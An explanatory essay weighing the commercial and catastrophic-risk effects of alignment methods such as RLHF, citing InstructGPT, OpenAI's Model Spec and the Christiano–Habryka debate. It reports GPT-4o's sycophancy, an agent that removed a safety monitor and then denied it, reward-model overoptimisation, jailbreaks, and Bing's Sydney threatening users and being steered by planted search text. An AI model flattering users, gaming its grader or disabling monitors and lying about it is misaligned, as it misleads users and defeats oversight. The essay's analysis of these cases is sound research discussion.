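# When alignment techniques mainly raise commercial usefulness rather than reduce catastrophic risk

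## Two effects an alignment technique can have

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of the motivation is fear that AI could help someone kill a great many people, or that people could lose control of it. But people will pay for a system that does what they intend, so many alignment techniques also improve the product. It is often hard to tell whether a given technique mainly reduces catastrophic risk or mainly improves the product.

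Instruction tuning has both effects. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is first trained to predict the next word of text from the internet, and at that stage it follows instructions only unreliably. In 2022 OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, trained its model GPT-3 to follow them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps. First, contractors write good answers to a range of prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. Next, the contractors rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The last two steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

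Tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions made it more useful to customers. Contractors who rated answers to customers' prompts preferred InstructGPT, a tuned version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT also ignored explicit constraints and made up facts less often. But it followed harmful instructions too. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that making language models better at following instructions also makes them "easier to misuse".

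The *product effect* of a technique is what it adds to a system's usefulness, to its sales, or to the company's permission to release it. The *risk effect* is what the technique takes off the chance of catastrophe, meaning mass death or lasting loss of human control:

risk effect = P(catastrophe without the technique) − P(catastrophe with it)

The first probability is for a world in which these particular people never did the work, though somebody else may well have done it a year later. The difference is negative if the technique makes catastrophe more likely.

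### Misuse and misalignment

Catastrophe could come from a person using an AI system or from the system itself. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misuse as a user deliberately instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent, such as a hacker getting its help to attack critical infrastructure. They define misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving answers that withstand human scrutiny but that it "knows" are wrong. They use "knows" loosely, so a bias learned in training also counts. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws a similar line between malicious use and malfunctions.

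A technique may reduce one of these risks and not the other. For example, software that blocks questions about growing pathogens hinders a would-be terrorist but does nothing about an AI system that pursues its own goals.

An alignment technique may even reduce the risk of catastrophe from misalignment while raising the risk from misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that several current techniques probably do this. Nobody can steer a wholly unaligned system, so nobody can use it to cause a planned catastrophe. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes the system steerable, but also more likely to give out hazardous information. Training for harmlessness makes this less likely, but users keep finding ways around it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument concerns future AI that surpasses people at virtually every cognitive task, and they concede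 that it is speculative. They also think the tradeoff is avoidable in principle. Work on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable under strange or hostile inputs, may reduce misuse without making the system easier to steer toward a new goal.

A technique can work as its developers hoped and still raise total risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that instruction tuning lowers the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from 3% to 2% but raises the chance of a misuse catastrophe from 1% to 2.5%. If the two never coincide, the total chance of catastrophe rises from 4% to 4.5%, so the risk effect is minus half a percentage point. A researcher who looked only at misalignment would report an improvement of one percentage point.

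### The main families of technique

Instruction tuning, usually with RLHF, shapes what a model tries to do with a request, and it is still close to the centre of what companies mean by alignment. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values. The company called one of them, faithfulness to human intent, "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

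Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. InstructGPT's researchers did not use it. They let the model comply with harmful requests and left refusals to later work. Users can get around refusal training with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to evade it. Anyone who can retrain the model has an easier method, since Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a tiny amount of further training can overwrite the refusal training.

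A content filter is a separate model or rule that checks a system's inputs and outputs and blocks some of them. It is often a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that an exchange is harmful. A company can tighten or loosen the filter without retraining the main model.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations rather than its outputs. Researchers hope to use it to catch a model that gives answers that look fine, but for the wrong reasons. Shah and colleagues treat it as a way to strengthen other defences, which seems right, because a discovery about a model's internal computations doesn't reduce risk until somebody acts on it.

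### Differential progress

One standard for judging mixed results comes from *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that probably nobody can prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

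In AI research the idea has become *differential progress*, which means advancing safety faster than general capability so that the balance between them improves. A technique that makes systems safer but adds as much to their dangerous abilities does not count as differential progress, just as Bostrom counted developments that advance offence and defence equally as neutral for security. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) applied this standard to individual researchers, arguing that they should improve safety by more than it would have improved by default. They also warned of *capability externalities*, which are gains in general capability that come as a side effect of safety research.

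Two people can accept the principle of differential progress and still disagree about whether more capable AI is a hazard or a remedy. Bostrom made an exception for neutral developments by countries "we identify as responsible", because these widen those countries' lead over potential enemies. An AI company can make the same case for itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika expected some to try, but thought it highly dubious that any team could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Bostrom's 2002 text also recommended developing superintelligence early, arguing that it would help against other dangers.

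### Why the two effects are hard to separate

The two effects often appear as a single change. Hendrycks and Mazeika use truthfulness as an example. A model can become more truthful by getting more facts right, by reporting honestly what it has learned, or by expressing the right amount of confidence. Getting more facts right is a capability gain, but it also raises scores on truthfulness tests. Human feedback has a similar problem. Users prefer smarter models, so training towards their preferences tends to produce smarter models. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

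Commercial success can also offset a safety gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A driver can lower the risk from a crash by going slower (less hazard), choosing safer roads (less exposure) or wearing a seat belt (less vulnerability). They offer this as a way of thinking about risk, not a formula, but rough arithmetic shows how added exposure can outweigh a reduced hazard. If a technique halves the danger in each use of a model but makes the model so useful that people put it in charge of four times as many things, the total danger doubles.

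No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can compare the number of catastrophes before and after an alignment technique is introduced, as engineers can compare road deaths before and after seat belts. Shah and colleagues point out that developers cannot wait to observe severe harms before deciding how to prevent them. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": early action may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

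Researchers instead use red teams, which play the attacker and try to extract dangerous help from a model, and *held-out audits*, which test how a model behaves in situations unlike those in its training. Both can expose a bad safeguard, but neither yields a probability of catastrophe. A real attacker may try harder than the red team did, and Shah and colleagues say that relating red-team results to overall risk still needs more research.

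The product effect shows up in a company's revenue, and the company can see every day who subscribes, who leaves and what people ask for. OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on prompts from its own customers and tested it on prompts from other customers. Ouyang and colleagues thought this feedback loop essential, since they could learn from it which methods worked on real requests, whereas earlier alignment research had been rather abstract. They also acknowledged that the approach does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. A team that can measure one effect clearly but only guess at the other will probably drift towards improving the one it can measure, whatever its intentions.

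Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is legally required to consider both effects. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to offer shares to the public, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". There is no procedure for checking that warning comparable to an audit of revenue.

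A company's commercial motive for using an alignment technique is weak evidence about how much the technique affects catastrophic risk. Car makers profit from good brakes, and those brakes still prevent crashes. Some critics nevertheless infer from the profit motive that alignment work mainly serves the product. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient, describes much alignment work at AI companies as "product development in disguise". It likens RLHF to a focus group and argues that values that make a chatbot generally useful are easier to write down than values that would prevent a catastrophe. On this view, RLHF teaches a chatbot to sound good without changing its underlying abilities. The suspicion is reasonable, and researchers who do fear catastrophe disagree about whether RLHF sped up the development of dangerous AI.

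### Four combinations

Each effect can be high or low, which gives four cases, and cars offer a familiar example of each.

Training a chatbot to match the tone a user likes, or to list a recipe's ingredients before the method, has a high product effect and a low risk effect. Like heated seats in a car, which help sales but save hardly any lives, this training makes people use the chatbot more without making any disaster less likely.

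A speed limiter on a sports car is the opposite case, because it reduces danger but few buyers want it. Similarly, AI developers would like to delete a model's knowledge of how to make dangerous pathogens. Shah and colleagues call this ideal, but say that it has so far proved technically elusive and may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. The model would be a worse tutor for biology students, and most other customers would notice no benefit. Companies have little commercial reason to fund this kind of work, so it is the most likely to be neglected.

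Some changes neither make a model more useful nor reduce catastrophic risk. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, such as the cannonball's density. The answer looks cautious but makes nobody safer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT answered this way because they had told contractors to reward humility.

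Brakes make a car both more useful and safer. Similarly, if an AI agent working through someone's files asks before deleting anything, customers will trust it with more work. The same habit would keep people in charge when much more is at stake, provided the agent still has it in those settings.

Safeguards that make a release possible can lower or raise risk, depending on what the company would have done without them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards presumably lowered the risk compared with releasing the same models without them. But if the companies would otherwise have held the models back, the safeguards may have raised it.

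## Instruction tuning: from InstructGPT to ChatGPT and after

Nearly every commercial chatbot has gone through some form of instruction tuning, and there is no dispute that this makes them more useful. How it affects risk is harder to determine and depends largely on what the training rewards.

### How RLHF works

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test that checked, among other things, how well they spotted harmful text. In the first step, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts, raising the probability it gave to each word the contractors had written. GPT-3 had learned from internet text in the same kind of way during its original training, but the contractors' text was better.

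In the second step, a contractor saw between four and nine answers to one prompt and put them in order. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From these pairs a smaller version of GPT-3, with 6 billion parameters, learned to give any answer a score. This is the *reward model*. Write r(x, y) for its score for answer y to prompt x, and suppose the contractor preferred answer A to answer B. Training tries to make the following quantity, the pairwise loss, as small as possible:

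loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer A. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, the probability is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31 (using natural logarithms). If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to one minus the probability, so it changes the scores more when the model ranks the pair wrongly (0.73) than when it ranks the pair correctly (0.27).

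The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to both would not change it. The researchers therefore shifted the scale so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The formula has no term for truth or danger, which affect the loss only by influencing the contractors' rankings. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate experiment, reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were not in the training data.

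The third step needs no new human labels, only customers' prompts. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. The trouble is that the reward model is only an imitation of the contractors. If the training pushes hard enough, the tuned model will find answers that the reward model overrates. So Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and maximised the average of

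r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability it assigned at the end of the first step. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3 and the penalty is 2.3β. A larger β keeps the model closer to the demonstrations and makes it less likely to learn answers that the reward model overrates.

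During training, the contractors put helpfulness first, even when a request was harmful. In the final tests they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers described as "what we really care about". At one stage the researchers had also asked contractors to mark answers as potentially harmful. They dropped this because it took too much guesswork about how somebody would use the text, and asked more specific questions, such as whether an answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Such questions are reasonable for a product but have very little to do with catastrophic risk.

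### InstructGPT's results, sorted by effect

| Result for InstructGPT | Size | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raters preferred the largest version to GPT-3 of the same size | 85% of comparisons | Product |
| The same, after researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples | 71% of comparisons | Product |
| It made up facts when working from a supplied text | 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3 | Mostly product |
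| It wrote toxic text when told to be respectful | About 25% less than GPT-3 | Mostly product |
| It showed social bias | No significant improvement | Neither |
| It lost ground on standard language tests | Partly reversed by a change in training | Product, negative |
| It followed instructions about code and in other languages | A few examples, no measurement | Possibly risk |

GPT-3 was too weak to cause a catastrophe, so InstructGPT cannot have prevented one in 2022. Any effect on catastrophic risk has to come through later, stronger models trained with the same method.

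Contractors who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences as those who had. The researchers found that the 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion GPT-3 by comparing how often raters preferred each to a third model, a large GPT-3 trained on the demonstrations alone. These results are solid evidence of what customers want. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions attached, and raters preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to public collections favouring tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and question answering. InstructGPT was trained on tasks from actual customers, who used the models for those easily marked tasks only about 18% of the time and for open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57% of the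 time.

The results on truthfulness are more mixed. The InstructGPT paper's introduction reports that the model gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The results section calls the improvements "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. When told to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to do so, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood confidently. Of the truthfulness results, this is probably the strongest candidate for reducing risk, because if the habit survived in a much stronger system, people could rely on that system to admit what it did not know. But the researchers could only check whether answers were true, not whether they were honest, which would require comparing them with what the model "believes".

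InstructGPT's toxicity results mostly reflect how well it follows instructions. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, no less toxic without that instruction, and more toxic when told to be toxic. The model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic, but raters liked its answers least. Ouyang and colleagues thought it might be writing very short or broken replies.

After reinforcement learning, the model did worse on standard tests of reading comprehension, picking the sensible ending to a passage, and translating French into English. The researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they added a third term to the objective, γ times the average of log π(z), where z is ordinary text from the original training, which rewards the model for still predicting that text well. The new term reduced all the losses and raised one score above GPT-3's, but the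 model still did worse than GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation.

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low alignment tax because they feared that companies would otherwise leave highly capable systems unaligned. This is a serious argument that keeping a product useful can help reduce risk, because companies may never use a safety technique that makes their product worse. But the argument only works if the technique makes highly capable systems safer, and a low alignment tax is not evidence that it does.

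The method also needed little computation. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 it took to train GPT-3. Users gained more from this fine-tuning than from making the model a hundred times larger. The researchers concluded, as a purely commercial company would have, that investing more in alignment was better value for their customers' tasks than training bigger models.

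People will not be able to supervise a powerful system on every task, so it matters a great deal whether instruction-following carries over to tasks nobody supervised. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet the model could write a story in French and answer questions about a program. GPT-3 could do these things too but needed more careful prompting. This evidence comes from a few hand-picked prompts, and InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

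### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, having trained it with the same method as InstructGPT. The main change in the data was that contractors wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

The closest available evidence of what reinforcement learning added to the product comes from comparing two models that OpenAI sold to developers that year. According to OpenAI's documentation, text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate contractors' demonstrations and the models' answers that contractors had given the top score. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with a reward model and PPO. If developers had strongly preferred text-davinci-003, that preference could be used to estimate roughly the commercial value of the reinforcement learning.

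This is a poor comparison, though. Text-davinci-002 had already been trained on human ratings, so the two models differ in how their training used human feedback. They were released months apart, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that held everything else fixed. Text-davinci-003 was also on the market for only days before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT was free for anyone to use on a website, which must account for some of its popularity.

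The InstructGPT experiments offer a cleaner comparison. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. The comparison is still imperfect because InstructGPT also had the benefit of the ranked answers. But raters clearly preferred even the model trained only on demonstrations to GPT-3, including when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. So if nobody had developed RLHF, companies could probably still have sold a fairly good chatbot, perhaps somewhat later. This matters for estimates of how much RLHF and ChatGPT sped up AI, which vary widely.

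### Rewarding users' approval: GPT-4o in spring 2025

By 2025 OpenAI was training ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users. In April it added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI gives its account of what followed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's first account of the episode,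 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As an invented example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, even if nobody decided to reward flattery. The explanation is tentative, and OpenAI also suspects that other changes in the update, such as those to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, contributed.

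The update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI later called the decision to launch wrong and said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for stopping a launch, even when user tests look good.

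In this small, well-documented case, training raised a measure of the product's appeal but made the model behave worse. OpenAI acknowledged risks to users' mental health, though the episode was not a near-catastrophe. OpenAI's published rules already discouraged sycophancy, so the company had unknowingly trained its model against its own stated intent.

The bad product lasted only a few days, so the market arguably worked. But this quick correction depended on the fault being visible within a weekend and the old version still being available. A model that misled people in ways they liked and could not detect would have kept its good ratings.

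### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI's Model Spec has always combined commercial and safety goals. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) opened with three goals: to release models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to keep the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. The first and third are commercial goals.

The October 2026 version of the Model Spec lists faithfulness to human intent first, followed by harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. Faithfulness to human intent does not permit the model to do whatever a user has in mind. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers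 direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both.

Parts of the new text read like a response to the GPT-4o episode. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model fails its users when it "optimizes for immediate approval" or when it privately decides what somebody "really" wants and acts on that. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret sending it, but the user decides. The model should also approach questions objectively unless a user explicitly asks it to take a side, and it should not guess what the user would like to hear.

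All of this would make a better assistant. The rules on oversight more plausibly reduce catastrophic risk, and most customers would never notice whether a model followed them. The model should support human attempts to correct it or shut it down, flag any evidence that it is misaligned, and not delegate tasks it is forbidden to do itself. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

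Mowshowitz welcomes the section on oversight but has several complaints. Users can now override the principle that a model should control its side effects, which they could not do before, although this may change little in practice. An earlier list of risks also separated misaligned goals from errors in carrying out a task, while the new one groups both as failures that originate with the model. This last complaint seems important because the two problems need different remedies. More capable models should make fewer errors without special effort, but there is no similar reason to expect their goals to improve.

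The Spec also states what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the week before, OpenAI had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Publishing the rules does not affect risk unless training makes the models follow them.

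### Which catastrophes following intent would prevent

If the training made a very capable system follow the intent of the people in charge of it, in new situations as well as familiar ones, it would rule out the classic misalignment disasters. Told to shorten a hospital's waiting list, the system would not delete patients from it. Nor would it wreck a power grid to meet a cost target, gather resources for some purpose of its own, or resist being switched off. For anyone who thinks misalignment is the main danger, this would be an enormous reduction in risk, even though the training also has commercial value.

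It would do nothing to stop a person who intends a catastrophe, so the Spec also needs firm limits on harmful help, which a company has to train or enforce separately. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for giving many people access to AI, so that a few people do not control it or keep its benefits. Wide access may well lower the danger of somebody seizing power with AI, but it also means that the system serves more people, including some who want to kill.

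Aligning a model to human intent also requires deciding whose intent counts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT to a particular set of contractors, researchers and customers, who may not want what everyone else wants. A customer might, for instance, want a model that keeps people on a website for as long as possible, which may not be good for those people. A government's wishes could conflict with its citizens' in the same way. Under the new Spec, the model should warn a person who is making a terrible mistake, then leave the decision to them as long as it falls within the limits. This preserves human control but leaves people free to misuse it.

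It is still unclear whether the training produces faithfulness at all. The reward model scores answers, and a system that follows people's intent can earn the same score as one that has learned to give answers its grader rates highly. The two behave differently only where the grader cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, which is likely to happen more often as systems take on work that people cannot check. Ouyang and colleagues respond that RLHF is a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. They point to a project that used human feedback to train a model to summarise whole books, a task that people find hard to judge directly. This is a sensible place to start, although people can still check these summaries by reading the book.

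## Whether research on human feedback sped up dangerous AI

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it would help prevent a catastrophe. Some people who share his fears think the work brought a catastrophe closer by making AI more useful, which drew money into the field. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano published a defence of the research. Critics replied in the comments, and the debate came to include estimates of the effect in dollars and weeks.

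### Christiano's defence

Christiano expected simple versions of RLHF to have problems, because the consequences of many actions are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to dismissed the approach because human judgements cost too much, and they had no interest in how it might fail later. Christiano considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that a demonstration with real people would be more convincing.

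Christiano's main argument for working on RLHF is that researchers should build the basic solution before they tackle the harder problems. It is hard to interest anyone in a flaw of RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw. More ambitious proposals that build on RLHF include *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and *recursive reward modelling*, in which AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. Like RLHF, both require a model to learn from a judge whose time is expensive, and Christiano thinks both could plausibly align systems somewhat more capable than people.

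Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up methods did not work well on GPT-3 and seem to have started working only later. He had underestimated the model size they needed by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent those years on ideas that work with small models. He called this the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact.

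He also argued that other people would have developed RLHF anyway, since more of them would have had a reason to as it became more valuable. In early 2023 he thought it mattered little to AI companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. In a separate exchange he guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored every side effect on capability, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He guessed that even an extra tenth working directly on capability would add only about 3%, because adding researchers brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power.

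One critic pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, because the safety benefits would have come without it. Christiano replied that most research matters by making things happen sooner. That seems right, but it also applies to the harm. If RLHF arrived a year early, its net effect on safety is what safety researchers achieved with the extra year minus the damage from companies having it a year early.

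Christiano's last main argument concerns an *overhang*, a gap between what AI systems could do and what people have so far got out of them. He argues that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, so progress would be slower for a while and then more abrupt once they noticed. Similarly, if the field holds back its spending now, it can increase spending faster later, so he would much rather the first AI systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. He also expects most of the useful safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study real deception instead of imagining it. He thinks these effects together cancel most of what the world would gain by avoiding RLHF to slow AI down.

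The overhang argument holds only if faster progress now means slower progress later. If a successful chatbot attracts money that stays in the field, progress may be faster both now and later. Christiano's remark about spending partly addresses this objection, since a field that already spends heavily has less room to grow suddenly, but any estimate of how much less is a guess.

Christiano acknowledged that these arguments do not make every RLHF project worthwhile. He wanted each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure. His examples included getting correct answers where human overseers cannot easily check them, preventing failures too rare to show up in training, and fixing cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers. By that test, making a chatbot more pleasant is not enough to justify a project as reducing catastrophic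 risk.

Long after publishing the defence, Christiano added a footnote estimating the harm. He guessed, "wildly" as he put it, that his work had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. They cover his part in OpenAI's early language models as well as RLHF, and he thought the case for harm was stronger for the language models.

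### ChatGPT and the $10 billion

Just after ChatGPT's success, Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum that many AI safety researchers use, found it hard to see how RLHF could be commercially unimportant. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of this to RLHF, which he took to be the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also did not accept that other developers were about to adopt RLHF themselves. Apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, he knew of no capabilities-focused laboratory that had set up its own RLHF system.

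Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3, that anyone could talk to ChatGPT directly, and that most people had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka disagreed. Good examples are laborious to write, and he thought RLHF gave a company finer control, including over controversial remarks, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought their biggest problem was their much weaker underlying models. The comparison of OpenAI's two davinci models could not settle this, since they differed in more than RLHF.

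Christiano at first misunderstood the $10 billion figure and thought it absurdly high, until Habryka explained how he had reached it. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending at companies like Google. He thought this could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on whether particular products succeeded. To reach $10 billion, ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that amount, which he found plausible for the most successful AI product so far. Another participant thought the totals were inflated, arguing that an extra $50 billion at one company would pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment, when the big technology companies employed roughly 100,000 to 200,000 people each.

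Christiano said he would probably accept that $10 billion was a 2% to 5% rise in total AI investment. He guessed that this would bring human-level AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought it one to four weeks closer overall, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka expected the $10 billion to go more directly towards human-level AI than most AI investment, with perhaps three to five times the effect per dollar, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had intensified the race far more than that.

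These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, and OpenAI could have done the research without releasing it. Christiano gave the example of Anthropic, which had trained a very similar assistant much earlier and used it for research without publicity, even though it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. He wanted critics to object to companies creating hype to gain an advantage, rather than to the safety research that makes a product viable.

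The release still depended partly on the research, because a company may have nothing fit to release without it. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks of speedup by his figures. If Christiano is right that imitation would have done nearly as well, the research accounts for only a small part of the one to four weeks he estimated. They disagree more about how good a chatbot OpenAI could have released without RLHF than about how much ChatGPT mattered.

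### Bing's Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot codenamed Sydney to its search engine, Bing, and it insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Habryka took this as new evidence that RLHF mattered commercially. He reasoned that if Sydney had received the next best training available, then RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it could not. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney.

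Sydney does suggest that ordinary ratings are incomplete evidence. Two chatbots can score about the same on everyday questions and still behave very differently when thousands of users try to provoke them, which matters a lot to a large company worried about its reputation. Another participant had guessed, before Sydney came up, that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. If so, RLHF may have affected whether companies were willing to release chatbots more than it affected how well the chatbots answered.

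But Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in that it searched the web, and some users planted text in the search results to steer it. It also repeated itself a great deal. Text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, even though they hadn't gone through RLHF, which suggests that Microsoft trained Sydney carelessly. Habryka agreed that poor data might be the explanation, but he remained sceptical and proposed a bet. Sydney is weak evidence about the value of RLHF because the whole argument rested on an outsider's guess about what Microsoft had done.

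### Whether to avoid work that companies can use

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argues that advances in safety and alignment in general, not only RLHF, almost always bring advanced AI closer because companies put them to use at once. When researchers find a better way to make an AI system do what people want, a company can ship products sooner and build better tools for its own programmers, who are developing the next system. Critch says the same of interpretability, which helps developers understand what they are building, and of truthfulness, since someone building an unsafe AI system also benefits from true answers.

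The second route, through a company's own programmers, does not depend on sales. A company that never released a chatbot could still use a well-aligned coding assistant to develop the next model. So the distinction between research and release, which supports Christiano's argument in the case of ChatGPT, gets weaker as AI does more of the AI research.

Critch wants researchers to think about who will use their results and for what, instead of assuming that anything called safety research must be helpful. He does not conclude that they should stop. He was happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public come to grips with AI, and he accepts that an earlier arrival can sometimes be safer, for the reason given in the overhang argument. He does not estimate the size of the speed-up, so his "almost always" could be true even if the speed-up were only a few minutes.

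Christiano has answered this kind of worry by arguing that avoiding useful work would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He compared it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. Safety researchers who avoided everything useful might also do no engineering, and so have no experience putting an alignment method into practice when it mattered.

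One of Christiano's opponents in the separate exchange proposed a compromise: avoid only work that raises general capability. Research on resisting hostile inputs or detecting anomalies could continue, because it makes a system more dependable without making it more intelligent. Christiano objected that unreliability and confident falsehoods were major obstacles to selling AI, so fixing them has commercial effects too. His opponent agreed that safety can attract customers but considered this much less dangerous than improving general capability, which researchers can also measure more easily.

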